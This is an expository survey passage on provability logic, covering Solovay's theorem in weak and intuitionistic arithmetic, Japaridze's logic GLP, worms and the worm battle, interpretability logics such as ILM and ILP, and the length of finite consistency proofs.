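Saitou and Noguchi completed a Lean proof of Solovay's first theorem in April 2025, without AI-generated code. They knew of no earlier machine-checked proof of any result on the arithmetical side of provability logic. Their 2026 paper on the project also covers the classification theorem.

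### Bounded and intuitionistic arithmetic

It is not known whether IΔ0 + exp is the weakest theory to which Solovay's first theorem applies. The standard test case is IΔ0 + Ω1, which replaces exponentiation with the weaker axiom that x to the power log x always exists. Every theorem of GL still holds for provability in this theory, but the usual proof of completeness fails at property 3, which requires T to prove that if f reaches i, then "f reaches i" has a proof in T. Checking where f goes means examining all the numbers up to some k to see which proofs they code. Written out in full, this check is exponentially longer than k itself, and without exponentiation T may not prove that such a long proof exists.

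Alessandro Berarducci and Rineke Verbrugge found suitable realizations for a restricted class of formulas in 1993, but the general question remains open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the answer may depend on unsolved problems in computational complexity.

*Heyting arithmetic* (HA) has the axioms of PA but uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume A∨¬A for every A. Solovay's proof fails at the start for HA, because the proof that f has a limit assumes that f either leaves its current point or stays there forever, and intuitionistic logic does not allow this assumption. The models are also more complicated, because they need a second relation to interpret "if … then". Sato (2026), in *Intuitionistic and Constructive Modal Logics for Classical Modal Logicians*, explains that there is more than one reasonable way to fit the two relations together.

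HA also obeys laws of provability that PA does not. One of them, due to Daniel Leivant, is

□(A∨B) → □(A∨□B).

We can show that this law fails for PA by taking A to be ¬B. PA proves ¬B∨B, so the law would require PA to prove B→□B for every B, but we have seen that it does not. Since PA contains HA, this shows that a stronger theory can satisfy fewer laws.

Visser and Zoethout wrote in 2018 that nobody knew the full provability logic of HA. In 2014, Mohammad Ardeshir and Mojtaba Mojtahedi had determined a related logic, consisting of the laws that hold when only Σ1 sentences replace the letters. These include laws, such as p→□p, that fail for some other sentences. Visser and Zoethout reproved this result with a version of Solovay's method that uses two provability predicates, one for each relation in the models. In 2022 Mojtahedi posted a manuscript online that proposes a solution for arbitrary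 sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the manuscript but does not say whether specialists accept the solution.

### Quantifiers

With quantifiers over numbers, we can express laws such as

□∀x A(x) → ∀x □A(x),

which PA proves for every formula A(x). The converse is false when A(x) is "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", since PA proves every instance but not the general statement. One would like a list of axioms for all such laws. The obvious candidate, GL with the usual rules for quantifiers, is not enough. Montagna showed in 1984 that there are laws it does not prove, and that it is not complete for any class of frames either.

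Valery Vardanyan proved in 1986, using ideas of Sergei Artemov, that no other list of axioms would work. If one did, a program could print all the laws one after another, and being a law would amount to the existence of a number that codes a derivation. The definition of a law has the more complicated form "*for every* realization, *there is* a proof in PA". Vardanyan showed that this complexity is unavoidable by reducing every question of the form "is it true that for all x there is a y such that …?", with a mechanical test in place of the dots, to the question whether some formula is a law.

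In 2006 Albert Visser and Maartje de Jonge extended this from PA to a wide range of other theories. However, Ana de Almeida Borges and Joost Joosten proved that the laws become decidable if we allow only ∧, ◇ and ∀ as logical symbols, and they gave a complete system for these laws. This restricted language cannot state Löb's axiom as a formula because it lacks negation and implication.

Quantifiers over *sentences* cause similar difficulties. One statement with such quantifiers is Warren Goldfarb's principle, provable in PA, that for any two sentences there is a third that is provable exactly when at least one of the two is. Vladimir Shavrukov showed in 1997 that no program can decide which statements of this kind are laws.

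### Infinitely long formulas

We saw that some infinite sets of formulas are unsatisfiable on the frames of GL although GL cannot derive ⊥ from them. With infinite conjunctions, we can write such a set as a single formula, which a complete logic must refute. *Infinitary provability logic* (Mojtahedi, Pakhomov and Soldà, 2026) presents a calculus for GL with countably infinite conjunctions and disjunctions. The calculus proves exactly the formulas valid on the frames of GL, and its derivations may contain infinite branches.

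PA has only finite sentences, so □ needs a new interpretation. This interpretation uses infinitely long sentences about sets, and its derivations are also infinite objects. The sentences and derivations must all belong to a fixed *admissible set*, a collection of sets that satisfies a weak set theory. The derivability conditions, the diagonal lemma and Löb's theorem carry over to this setting. Every law in a more conventional axiom system, whose derivations have no infinite branches, for infinitary GL also carries over.

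Solovay's construction also works for certain countable admissible sets, assuming the set-theoretic axiom of constructibility. Every law of provability is then a theorem of the calculus with infinite branches. The true provability logic therefore lies between the two systems, but nobody knows whether those systems prove the same formulas.

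## Logics with several notions of provability (GLP)

GL has one operator, for provability from the axioms of T. We get stronger notions of provability by also letting proofs use true sentences that T may not prove.

A Πₙ sentence begins with n alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "for all", and its remaining quantifiers are bounded. Σₙ sentences start with "there is" instead. For each n, [n]A means that A follows from T together with all true Πₙ sentences.

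[0] is the □ of GL, because T already proves every true sentence whose quantifiers are all bounded. [1] is much stronger. If T is PA, [1]Con(PA) is true because Con(PA) is a true Π1 sentence. Goldbach's conjecture is also Π1, so it is 1-provable if it is true. The twin prime conjecture is Π2, so if it is true, it is 2-provable.

No program can check such proofs, since none can list the true Π₁ sentences. But arithmetic can define truth for Πₙ sentences, so it can express [n]A as the Σₙ₊₁ sentence "there is a true Πₙ sentence π such that T proves π→A".

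We write ⟨n⟩A for ¬[n]¬A, which means that T + A is consistent with all true Πₙ sentences. Equivalently, every Σₙ sentence that T + A proves is true. So ⟨0⟩⊤ is Con(T), and ⟨1⟩⊤ expresses the Σ₁-soundness of T.

Giorgi Japaridze introduced these operators in 1986 with a different reading, based on the *ω-rule*, which infers "for all x, F(x)" from the infinitely many premises F(0), F(1), F(2), .... For Japaridze, [1]A meant that A follows from T and the results of applying the rule to theorems of T, [2]A meant the same with two nested applications, and so on. A single application yields every true Π1 sentence, because T proves each instance of such a sentence. According to *Periodic frames* (2024), Konstantin Ignatiev later showed that any sufficiently strong sequence of sound provability predicates gives the same logic, so we can use the simpler reading with true Πₙ sentences.

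### The axioms and Japaridze's theorem

The logic is called GLP. It has the axioms and rules of GL for each [n], and two axioms that connect the operators:

- [m]A → [n]A, for m ≤ n
- ⟨m⟩A → [n]⟨m⟩A, for m < n

The laws of GL hold for [n] because it satisfies the derivability conditions. D1 is immediate, and D2 follows by combining the two true sentences used in the proofs. D3 holds because [n]A is a Σₙ₊₁ sentence and T proves that every true Σₙ₊₁ sentence is n-provable. Such a sentence has the form "there is an x such that π(x)", and it follows from a true instance π(k), which is one of the permitted extra axioms. Löb's theorem for [n] then follows as usual.

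The first connecting axiom holds because every true Πₘ sentence can also be used as an axiom for n-provability. The second holds because ⟨m⟩A is a Πₘ₊₁ sentence, so if it is true, it can be used as an axiom for n-provability. The simplest case of the second axiom is Con(T)→[1]Con(T), whereas the second incompleteness theorem gives Con(T)→¬[0]Con(T).

Japaridze proved that these axioms are complete. If T is sound and contains PA, then

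*GLP ⊢ A exactly when T ⊢ r(A) for every realization r.*

Beklemishev and Gabelaia (2012), in *Topological interpretations of provability logic*, weaken soundness to the assumption that T + ⟨n⟩⊤ is consistent for each n. Japaridze's proof was technically difficult. Ignatiev simplified it in 1993, and Icard and Joosten (2012) note in *Provability and Interpretability Logics with Restricted Realizations* that he needed only a modest amount of arithmetic. Beklemishev simplified the proof further, and *A Many-Sorted Variant of Japaridze's Polymodal Provability Logic* (2016) describes his version as close to Solovay's original construction.

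### Why GLP has no adequate frames

Solovay's construction starts from a frame on which the formula fails. For GLP, this is already a problem with just [0] and [1]. Suppose a frame has a relation for each operator and all theorems of GLP are valid on it.

1. Since [0]p→[1]p is valid, every point that x sees by the relation for [1] is also one that it sees by the relation for [0].
2. Since ⟨0⟩p→[1]⟨0⟩p is valid, if x sees y by [1] and z by [0], then y sees z by [0].
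3. Suppose x sees y by [1]. By line 1, x also sees y by [0], so we can take z to be y in line 2. Then y sees itself by [0], which Löb's axiom for [0] forbids.

So no point has a successor under the relation for [1], and [1]⊥ is valid on every frame for GLP. But GLP does not prove [1]⊥, which is false whenever T is sound.

The completeness proofs avoid this problem in different ways. Becker and Sierra Miranda explain that Japaridze used two models at once, with the conflicting properties in separate models. Ignatiev and Beklemishev instead used weaker logics that have adequate frames. Beklemishev's logic J, which *On the unification problem for GLP* (2024) also uses, replaces [m]A→[n]A with two of its consequences, [m]A→[n][m]A and [m]A→[m][n]A, which removes line 1 of the argument. Sierra Miranda has announced a proof for GLP that uses failed proof searches instead of models, as Becker and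 Sierra Miranda did for GL and ER.

### Topologies and large cardinals

In the topological interpretation of GL, ◇A stands for the set of limit points of A in a scattered space. For GLP, we need a sequence of scattered topologies τ₀, τ₁, τ₂, … on the same points, and ⟨n⟩A stands for the set of τₙ-limit points of A. Every set open in τₙ must be open in τₙ₊₁, and the set of τₙ-limit points of any set must also be open in τₙ₊₁. The first condition means that a set gains no limit points in later topologies, which gives ⟨n⟩A→⟨m⟩A for m ≤ n. The second gives ⟨m⟩A→[n]⟨m⟩A for m < n.

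Such spaces avoid the problem with frames because a point can be a limit of A without being related to any particular point of A. Every neighbourhood of the point contains members of A, but different neighbourhoods may contain different members.

The ordinals are a natural example. The open sets of τ₀ are the initial segments, and each later topology adds only the open sets needed to satisfy the second property.

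| Topology | First limit point | When α is a limit point of A |
|---|---|---|
| τ₀ | 1 | A has a member below α |
| τ₁ | ω | α is a limit ordinal and A has members arbitrarily far up below α |
| τ₂ | ω₁, the first uncountable ordinal | no countable sequence climbs to α, and A meets every closed unbounded subset of α |
| τ₃ | the first "doubly reflecting" cardinal, if there is one | α is doubly reflecting and A satisfies a further condition of this kind |

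The existence of a doubly reflecting cardinal implies that ZFC is consistent, so if ZFC is consistent, it does not prove that such a cardinal exists. It is then also consistent with ZFC that τ₃ has no limit points. In that case, [3]⊥ is valid on this space, and GLP is not complete for it.

Even for a single operator, completeness can depend on set-theoretic assumptions. Andreas Blass proved that if every set is constructible in Gödel's sense, GL is complete for τ₂ on a long enough initial segment of the ordinals. But if ZFC is consistent with the existence of weakly Mahlo cardinals, another kind of large cardinal, then it is also consistent with this completeness result being false.

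Beklemishev and Gabelaia proved without any such assumption that GLP is complete for topological spaces, and that one countable space is enough. They obtained its topologies by a non-constructive argument and left open whether some natural space would also work. The more recent *Provability Models* (2025) gives a different semantics, for which GLP is strongly complete. The completeness proof uses a model whose points are all the maximal consistent sets of formulas, and the paper leaves open whether a decidable class of models would suffice.

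### Worms

A *worm* is a formula ⟨n₁⟩⟨n₂⟩…⟨nₖ⟩⊤, which we can write as the string n₁n₂…nₖ. For example, 01 is ⟨0⟩⟨1⟩⊤, the statement that T remains consistent if we add its Σ1-soundness. The empty worm is ⊤.

We put worm A below worm B if GLP ⊢ B→⟨0⟩A, that is, if B implies the consistency of T + A. Any two worms are comparable in this ordering unless GLP proves them equivalent. Calculations with worms mostly use one law, which holds for m < n:

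⟨n⟩A ∧ ⟨m⟩B ↔ ⟨n⟩(A ∧ ⟨m⟩B).

We can move ⟨m⟩B inside because, if it is true, it is available as an axiom for n-provability. For example, the worm 1 lies above 0, 00, 000 and so on:

1. ⟨1⟩⊤ → ⟨0⟩⊤, by the first connecting axiom.
2. ⟨1⟩⊤ → ⟨1⟩⟨0⟩⊤, from line 1 by the law.
3. ⟨1⟩⊤ → ⟨0⟩⟨0⟩⊤, from line 2 by the first connecting axiom.

Repeating the last two steps gives any number of zeros. Line 2 also shows that 10 is equivalent to 1, whereas 01 is stronger in this ordering.

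If we give the empty worm place 0, the worms 0, 00 and 000 have places 1, 2 and 3, and the worm 1 has the first infinite place, ω. Two rules give many other places. Putting a 0 in front of a worm moves it up one place, and adding 1 to every number in a nonempty worm moves it from place α to place ω^α. Both rules follow from a topological model for formulas without letters that Thomas Icard built from ordinals.

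| Worm | How we get it | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 with a 0 in front | 2 |
| 1 | 0 raised by 1 | ω |
| 01 | 1 with a 0 in front | ω + 1 |
| 11 | 00 raised by 1 | ω² |
| 2 | 1 raised by 1 | ω^ω |
| 12 | 01 raised by 1 | ω^(ω+1) |
| 3 | 2 raised by 1 | ω^(ω^ω) |

The places of 1, 2, 3, … approach the ordinal ε₀, the first ordinal α for which ω^α = α. The places of worms are exactly the ordinals below ε₀. So there is no infinite descending sequence of worms, which *Worms and Spiders* (2016) credits to Ignatiev.

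This linear ordering also limits what worms can express. Icard and Joosten consider realizations that replace the letters of GL with arithmetical sentences built from the operators [n] without letters. Over primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory, these realizations satisfy extra laws that hold only on frames without branching. These sentences therefore cannot replace those in Solovay's construction.

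### A consistency proof for PA

Beklemishev (2001) used this ordering to analyse PA in *Provability algebras and proof-theoretic ordinals, I*. His method gives a new version of Gentzen's consistency proof. Let T now be elementary arithmetic (EA). The proof needs three facts, which Fernández-Duque, Joosten and colleagues (2021) set out in *Arithmetical and Hyperarithmetical Worm Battles*.

- Adding ⟨n+1⟩⊤ to EA gives IΣₙ, the theory with induction for Σₙ formulas, for n ≥ 1. So adding ⟨n⟩⊤ for every n gives PA.
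- If we add to EA the axiom that towers of exponentials exist, the resulting theory EA⁺ proves that EA is Σ1-sound.
- ⟨n+1⟩B proves the same Πₙ₊₁ sentences over EA as the infinite list ⟨n⟩B, ⟨n⟩(B∧⟨n⟩B), … does. If B is a worm, each sentence on the list is equivalent to a worm below ⟨n+1⟩B. EA⁺ proves this fact, called the *reduction property*.

We prove in EA⁺, by induction along the ordering of worms, that EA + A is consistent for every worm A. Assume this holds for every worm below A.

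1. If A is empty, EA + A is just EA, which is Σ1-sound and therefore consistent.
2. If A is ⟨0⟩B, then B lies below A, so EA + B is consistent. This means that A is a true Π1 sentence. A Σ1-sound theory does not refute a true Π1 sentence, so EA + A is consistent.
3. If A is ⟨n+1⟩B, a contradiction in EA + A would, by the reduction property, already follow from a sentence on the list. But that sentence is equivalent to a worm below A, so it is consistent with EA.

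In particular, EA + ⟨n⟩⊤ is consistent for every n. A proof of 0 = 1 in PA would use only finitely many axioms, all of which follow from EA + ⟨n⟩⊤ for some n. So PA is consistent.

Everything here except the induction up to ε₀ can be carried out in PA. By the second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it does not prove this induction, even though the statement we prove by it is only Π1. Someone who doubts induction up to ε₀ will find this proof no more convincing than Gentzen's. But Gentzen assigned ordinals to derivations, whereas here they come from the consistency statements, which makes it easier to see why ε₀ is the ordinal for PA.

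### The worm battle

The reduction property also suggests a game with strings of numbers, which *The Worm principle* presents as a version of the Hydra battle, an older game with similar properties. In the form that Fernández-Duque and colleagues use, move k changes the worm as follows:

- If the first number is 0, delete it.
- Otherwise, take the longest initial block in which no number is smaller than the first. Lower its first number by 1, and replace the block by k + 1 copies of the result. The rest of the worm stays as it is.

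The worm 1 becomes 00, then 0, and dies on move 3. The worm 2 lasts longer.

| After move | Worm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 010101 |
| 3 | 10101 |
| 4 | 000000101 |
| 10 | 101 |
| 11 | thirteen 0s, then 1 |
| 24 | 1 |
| 25 | twenty-six 0s |
| 51 | empty |

If we start with 3, the first two moves give 22 and 121212, and the third gives four copies of 021212.

Every battle ends, because each move produces a worm lower in the ordering. For any particular starting worm, PA can prove this by writing out the whole battle. But PA does not prove that every worm dies. Papafilippou (2020), in *Independent Combinatoric Worm Principles for First Order Arithmetic and Beyond*, describes this statement as equivalent to the Σ1-soundness of PA, so a proof of it in PA would yield a proof of Con(PA).

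One direction of this equivalence uses Löb's theorem for [1]. Suppose a battle never ends, and add 1 to every number in each of its worms. Each new worm implies that EA together with the next one is Σ1-sound. We saw that Löb's theorem rules out a provable sequence of sound theories in which each proves the consistency of the next. The same argument works for [1], because "this battle never ends" is a Π1 sentence and so is 1-provable if true. So none of these theories is Σ1-sound. But PA proves every worm, so it contains the first theory and is not Σ1-sound either.

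Fernández-Duque and colleagues also show that the statement restricted to worms with numbers up to n is equivalent to the Σ1-soundness of IΣₙ. So IΣ1 does not prove that every worm made of 0s and 1s dies, but PA does. If worms may also contain infinite ordinals below ω·2, the corresponding statement is equivalent to the Σ1-soundness of ACA, a theory of numbers and sets stronger than PA.

The equivalence fails if the worm always grows back just one or two copies, as Weiermann explains in the mailing-list reply *invitation to comment*. He also gives an exact threshold for how quickly the number of copies must increase before PA can no longer prove that every battle ends.

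### How hard GLP is to decide

GLP is decidable, and Ilya Shapirovsky showed in 2008 that its decision problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for GL. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a polynomial-time procedure for formulas without letters, but this holds only if we fix in advance how many different operators a formula may contain. Pakhomov proved in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* (2013) that the problem for these formulas is also PSPACE-complete if there is no such limit.

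The consistency proof needs much less than all of GLP. Worms and the law for combining them belong to its *strictly positive* fragment, which consists of implications A→B where A and B contain only letters, ⊤, ∧ and the operators ⟨n⟩. Evgeny Dashkov proved in 2012 that this fragment is decidable in polynomial time and complete for finite frames. Full GLP is not complete for frames, but the fragment can be because Löb's axiom is not expressible in it, so points may be related to themselves.

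## Logics of interpretability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that GL does not distinguish theories with finitely many axioms, such as IΣ1, from other theories, such as PA. Interpretability logic does distinguish them, because it has an operator expressing that one theory can be translated into another.

### Translating one theory into another

In elliptic plane geometry, any two lines meet. Joosten and Visser (2020), in *The Interpretability Logic Of All Reasonable Arithmetical Theories*, describe how to find this geometry inside ordinary three-dimensional space. Given a fixed point O, the "points" are the lines through O and the "lines" are the planes through O. A "point" lies on a "line" when the plane contains the Euclidean line. Two different planes through O always share a line through O, so two different "lines" always meet in a "point". The other axioms of elliptic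 geometry also become theorems of Euclidean geometry.

A translation from the language of U into the language of T uses a formula δ(x) to pick out the objects that will serve as the objects of U, and replaces each relation symbol of U with a formula in the language of T. We first rewrite functions such as + as relations. The translation keeps the connectives and restricts the quantifiers to objects satisfying δ, so "for all x, A" becomes "for all x with δ(x), the translation of A". If T proves the translation of every axiom of U, the translation is an *interpretation* of U in T. It then defines a model of U inside every model of T.

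An interpretation of U in T turns a contradiction in U into a contradiction in T, so U is consistent if T is. According to *Finitely Axiomatized Theories Lack Self-Comprehension* (2021), even Buss's weak theory S¹₂ then proves Con(T)→Con(U). We can therefore compare the strength of theories in different languages, where it makes no sense to ask whether one proves the other's axioms. Saitou and Noguchi point out that a machine-checked interpretation of PA in set theory would extend their Lean proofs of the incompleteness theorems to set theory. They know of no earlier work that formalized interpretability in a proof assistant.

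Interpretability logic fixes a theory T and adds to GL the operator ▷, where

A ▷ B means that T + A interprets T + B.

This operator can also express provability. T proves A exactly when T + ¬A is inconsistent, so □A is equivalent to ¬A ▷ ⊥.

### The basic logic IL

IL has the axioms and rules of GL and five axioms for ▷.

| Axiom | In words | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| □(A→B) → (A▷B) | If T proves A→B, then T + A interprets T + B. | Leave every formula unchanged. |
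| (A▷B)∧(B▷C) → (A▷C) | Interpretability is transitive. | Apply one translation after the other. |
| (A▷C)∧(B▷C) → ((A∨B)▷C) | If T + A and T + B both interpret T + C, so does T + (A∨B). | Use the translation for A if A is true, and otherwise the one for B. |
| (A▷B) → (◇A→◇B) | If T + A interprets T + B and is consistent, so is T + B. | Translate a contradiction in T + B into one in T + A. |
| ◇A ▷ A | T plus "T + A is consistent" interprets T + A. | Build a model of T + A. |

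The last axiom is an arithmetical version of the completeness theorem, by which every consistent theory has a model. The usual proof, due to Henkin, constructs the model out of symbols:

1. Add infinitely many new constants to the language and list all its sentences.
2. Go through the list. Add each sentence to T + A if the result is consistent, and otherwise add its negation.
3. Whenever you add a sentence "there is an x such that F(x)", also add F(c) for an unused constant c.
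4. Let the constants be the objects of the model, and let a relation hold between them when the resulting set contains the sentence stating that it does.

Constants and sentences have codes, so an arithmetical formula can define this set. If T is PA, then T + ◇A proves by induction that the set is consistent and contains every axiom of T + A. Reading membership in the set as truth gives the interpretation. Joosten and Visser explain that the construction works in almost any arithmetical theory, because it can be done on a definable cut if the theory has too little induction.

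The axiom guarantees the truth of A only in the internal model, whose numbers may differ from the ones we started with. T does not generally prove ◇A→A, which says that if A is consistent with T, then A is true.

The axiom ◇A ▷ A also gives a new proof of D3. Together with the fourth axiom, it implies ◇◇A→◇A, and the contrapositive for ¬A is □A→□□A. This proof uses a model inside a model instead of the earlier formal calculation that checks a proof.

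### T interprets its own inconsistency

The formalized second incompleteness theorem, Con(T)→¬□Con(T), is ◇⊤→◇□⊥ in modal notation. We can now derive a striking consequence in IL.

1. ◇⊤ → ◇□⊥, by the formalized second incompleteness theorem.
2. ◇⊤ ▷ ◇□⊥, from line 1 by necessitation and the first axiom.
3. ◇□⊥ ▷ □⊥, by the last axiom.
4. ◇⊤ ▷ □⊥, from lines 2 and 3 by transitivity.
5. □⊥ ▷ □⊥, by the first axiom.
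6. (◇⊤∨□⊥) ▷ □⊥, from lines 4 and 5 by the third axiom.
7. ⊤ ▷ □⊥, because ◇⊤∨□⊥ is a tautology.

By Feferman's theorem, T interprets T + ¬Con(T). If a model M of T satisfies ¬Con(T), then M is already a model of T + ¬Con(T). If M satisfies Con(T), then by the second incompleteness theorem it also satisfies "T + ¬Con(T) is consistent", and we can build a model of that theory inside M.

Interpretations are a standard way to prove relative consistency. Feferman's theorem provides an interpretation showing that adding ¬Con(T) to T creates no new contradiction, but ¬Con(T) is false if T is consistent. A relative consistency proof is therefore no evidence that the added sentence is true, or even that the new theory is Σ1-sound.

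By Pudlák's theorem, no consistent T interprets Q + Con(T). Adding Con(T) to T therefore gives a stronger theory when we compare theories by interpretability, but adding ¬Con(T) does not.

What a theory proves about consistency can thus depend on which of its objects we treat as numbers. Gödel–Bernays set theory, as we saw, proves Con(ZF) for the numbers in a certain cut. Joosten and Visser add that the theory neither proves nor refutes Con(ZF) for the usual numbers, but refutes it for the numbers of an internal model built by Henkin's method.

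Visser (2026), in *Self-Interpretations and Krajíček-Theories*, takes this further for a theory A with finitely many axioms. An interpretation of S¹₂ in A supplies the numbers. For large enough n, A interprets A plus the statement that one of these numbers codes a proof of ⊥ from A using only formulas of complexity up to n. Visser repeats this step for every choice of numbers to get an extension of A that proves its own inconsistency whichever numbers we choose. A interprets each finite part of this extension.

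### Veltman frames

Frank Veltman found a possible-worlds semantics for IL while working on the logic of conditionals. A Veltman frame is a frame for GL with an additional relation for each point w, which holds only between points that w sees. If this relation holds from u to v, we say that u *leads to* v at w. Every point that w sees leads to itself, the relation is transitive, and u leads to v whenever u sees v. Then

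A ▷ B is true at w if every point that w sees and where A is true leads, at w, to a point where B is true.

We can think of u as a model and v as a model defined inside it. ◇A ▷ A is valid because u leads to every point it sees. De Jongh and Veltman proved that IL is complete for these frames, as *Ultrafilter Extensions for Veltman Semantics* (2026) recounts. Joosten and Visser add that finite frames are enough for completeness, so IL is decidable.

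But IL does not contain every law of interpretability in arithmetic. For example, it does not prove (⊤▷◇⊤)→□⊥, which means that if T interprets T + Con(T), then T is inconsistent. In a countermodel, w sees a and b, a sees b, and a and b lead to each other at w. Both lead to a, where ◇⊤ is true, so ⊤▷◇⊤ is true at w, but □⊥ is false at w.

### Different logics for different theories

Two further axioms separate PA from theories with finitely many axioms:

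- M: (A▷B) → ((A∧□C) ▷ (B∧□C))
- P: (A▷B) → □(A▷B)

M holds for PA because PA has full induction. Suppose that a translation interprets PA + B in PA + A. In any model of PA + A, the translation defines an internal model of PA + B. We can match the outer model's 0 with the internal 0, its 1 with the internal 1, and so on. PA proves by induction that this matches every outer number with an internal one, and that the matched numbers form an initial segment of the internal numbers. If □C is true in the outer model, some number codes a proof of C, and its match codes a proof of C in the internal model, so □C is true there too. The same translation therefore interprets PA + (B∧□C) in PA + (A∧□C). The internal model can have additional numbers, which is why it may satisfy ¬Con(PA) when the outer model does not.

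This argument can fail for a theory like IΣ1, because the formula that defines the matching may be too complex for the theory's induction axioms. Pudlák showed that the matching still works on some definable cut. But the code of the proof of C may lie outside the cut, and then the internal model need not contain a proof of C.

P holds for theories with finitely many axioms because we can combine the axioms into a single sentence. A▷B then means that there is a translation for which T + A proves the translations of this sentence and of B. That is a Σ1 statement, so by Σ1-completeness T proves that if it is true, it is provable. For PA, we need a proof for each of infinitely many axioms, which puts a "for all" inside the statement, so Σ1-completeness no longer applies.

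Adding M to IL gives ILM, and adding P gives ILP. Alessandro Berarducci and Volodya Shavrukov independently proved that ILM is the interpretability logic of PA. Visser proved that ILP is the interpretability logic of every suitable finitely axiomatized theory that proves towers of exponentials exist. Like Solovay, they embedded finite models into arithmetic.

One can confirm with small frames that neither logic contains the other. In frames for ILM, if u leads to v at some point and v sees z, then u sees z. In frames for ILP, if w sees x, x sees u, and u leads to v at w, then u also leads to v at x.

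- *P fails on a frame for ILM.* Let w see a, b and c, let a see b, and let a and b lead to c at w. Make p true only at b and q only at c. Then p▷q is true at w. It is false at a, which sees b but not c, so □(p▷q) is false at w.
- *M fails on a frame for ILP.* Let w see a, b and c, let b see c, and let a lead to b and c at w. Make p true only at a and q only at b. Then p▷q is true at w. But p∧□⊥ is true at a, while q∧□⊥ is true nowhere because b sees c. So M fails when C is ⊥.

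By the completeness theorems, PA does not prove every instance of P, and the theories Visser considered do not prove every instance of M.

Many theories fall outside both results. Elementary arithmetic, for example, is finitely axiomatizable but does not prove that towers of exponentials exist. *Feferman Interpretability* (Joosten, Mikec and Visser, 2024) reports that logicians have described this theory's interpretability logic using frames but have no list of axioms for it. The interpretability logic of primitive recursive arithmetic is also unknown, although Icard and Joosten proved that it is strictly weaker than ILM.

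### The search for the laws that hold in every theory

Joosten and Visser ask which principles hold in every reasonable theory. They require such a theory to contain a modest amount of arithmetic and to code finite sequences of all its objects. They deliberately leave the exact definition open, hoping to find a class of theories for which the answer is elegant.

Any such principle must belong to both ILM and ILP. One example is M₀, (A▷B) → ((◇A∧□C) ▷ (B∧□C)). In ILM, we get ◇A▷B from ◇A▷A and A▷B, and then apply M. The derivation in ILP is different:

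1. □(A▷B), from A▷B by P.
2. □(◇A→◇B), by the fourth axiom of IL.
3. (◇A∧□C) ▷ (◇B∧□C), by the first axiom.
4. (◇A∧□C) ▷ ◇(B∧□C), because □C implies □□C.
5. (◇A∧□C) ▷ (B∧□C), by the last axiom.

We can prove M₀ for all reasonable theories by repairing the ILM argument with cuts. Let J be a cut on which the outer and internal numbers match. A proof of C may have a code outside J, but T proves that for every number x there is a proof in T that x belongs to J, built up through the binary digits of x. So □C implies that T proves "C has a proof with its code in J". Therefore, if T + A is consistent, it remains consistent when we add this statement. In a model of the resulting theory, the internal model of T + B also contains the proof of C.

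The table lists the main principles.

| | Principle | ILM | ILP | All reasonable theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | (A▷B) → ((A∧□C) ▷ (B∧□C)) | yes | no | no |
| P | (A▷B) → □(A▷B) | no | yes | no |
| W | (A▷B) → (A ▷ (B∧□¬A)) | yes | yes | yes |
| M₀ | (A▷B) → ((◇A∧□C) ▷ (B∧□C)) | yes | yes | yes |
| P₀ | (A▷◇B) → □(A▷B) | yes | yes | yes |
| R | (A▷B) → (¬(A▷¬C) ▷ (B∧□C)) | yes | yes | yes |
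| | (A▷◇B) → □(A▷◇B) | yes | yes | no |

W supplies the law missing from IL. When A is ⊤ and B is ◇⊤, W says that ⊤▷◇⊤ implies ⊤▷(◇⊤∧□⊥), which in turn implies □⊥. The last row shows that the common logic is strictly weaker than the intersection of ILM and ILP.

Logicians first conjectured that adding W to IL would give the interpretability logic of all reasonable arithmetical theories, and then that adding W and M₀ would. In 1998, Visser strengthened a condition on frames to try to simplify a completeness proof, and was surprised to find that the corresponding principle, P₀, held in every reasonable theory. In 2000, he and Joosten conjectured that adding W, M₀ and P₀ was enough. *A new principle in the interpretability logic of all reasonable arithmetical theories* (2020), a late posting of an older result, refutes this conjecture with the principle R.

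*Two series of formalized interpretability principles for weak systems of arithmetic* (2015) then added two infinite series of valid principles. It also conjectured that the common logic is the logic of a certain class of Veltman frames, replacing earlier conjectures that listed axioms.

The proofs for these series used cuts. Joosten, Mikec and Visser gave new proofs in 2024 by adapting P to theories with infinitely many axioms. Given a translation k, they replace T by a theory that keeps an axiom φ only together with the code of a proof of φ's translation. If k is an interpretation, every axiom has such a proof, so the new theory has the same theorems as T. But T can prove that k interprets the new theory without proving that k interprets T, because each axiom of the new theory comes with a proof of its translation. This gives a version of P in which the new theory replaces T inside the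 box. The idea comes from Feferman's altered description of the axioms of PA.

These results add no new principles to the list, and Joosten and colleagues still treat the full logic as unknown. They call the question "koan-like" because answering it requires working out what "reasonable" means. Maarten de Rijke solved a restricted version, in which ▷ occurs only in formulas of the form ⊤▷A.

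## Proofs of bounded length

□A means that A has a proof in T, however long. To take length into account, let □ₖA mean that A has a proof in T with at most k symbols. Only finitely many strings are that short, so a finite check settles whether □ₖA is true. T therefore proves □ₖA if it is true and ¬□ₖA if it is false.

In particular, for each n, a consistent T proves ¬□ₙ⊥, the statement that no contradiction has a proof with at most n symbols. (The earlier statements Conₙ(PA) limited the axioms and the complexity of the formulas instead of the length.) Checking every string with at most n symbols gives a proof of ¬□ₙ⊥ whose length grows exponentially with n. The question is how much shorter a proof can be. The sentence ¬□ₙ⊥ itself has only about log n symbols, because we write numbers in binary.

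### The length of a finite consistency proof

In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved, in unpublished work, that every proof of ¬□ₙ⊥ in T has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0 that depends on T. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Pudlák describes the argument as a version of Gödel's proof that keeps track of proof lengths. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence Dₙ such that T ⊢ Dₙ ↔ ¬□ₙDₙ. Informally, Dₙ is the sentence "I have no proof with at most n symbols".

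1. If T is consistent, every proof of Dₙ has more than n symbols. A shorter proof would make □ₙDₙ true, so T would prove □ₙDₙ and therefore ¬Dₙ.
2. A proof of Dₙ with at most n symbols would also lead to a fairly short contradiction. Writing out the check of that proof gives a proof of □ₙDₙ, and hence of ¬Dₙ. The check has polynomial length, so for large n the contradiction has at most m = n^c symbols, where c is fixed.
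3. T can prove line 2 for all n at once. So T ⊢ ¬□ₘ⊥ → Dₙ, and the proof of this implication needs only about log n symbols, most of them for writing n.
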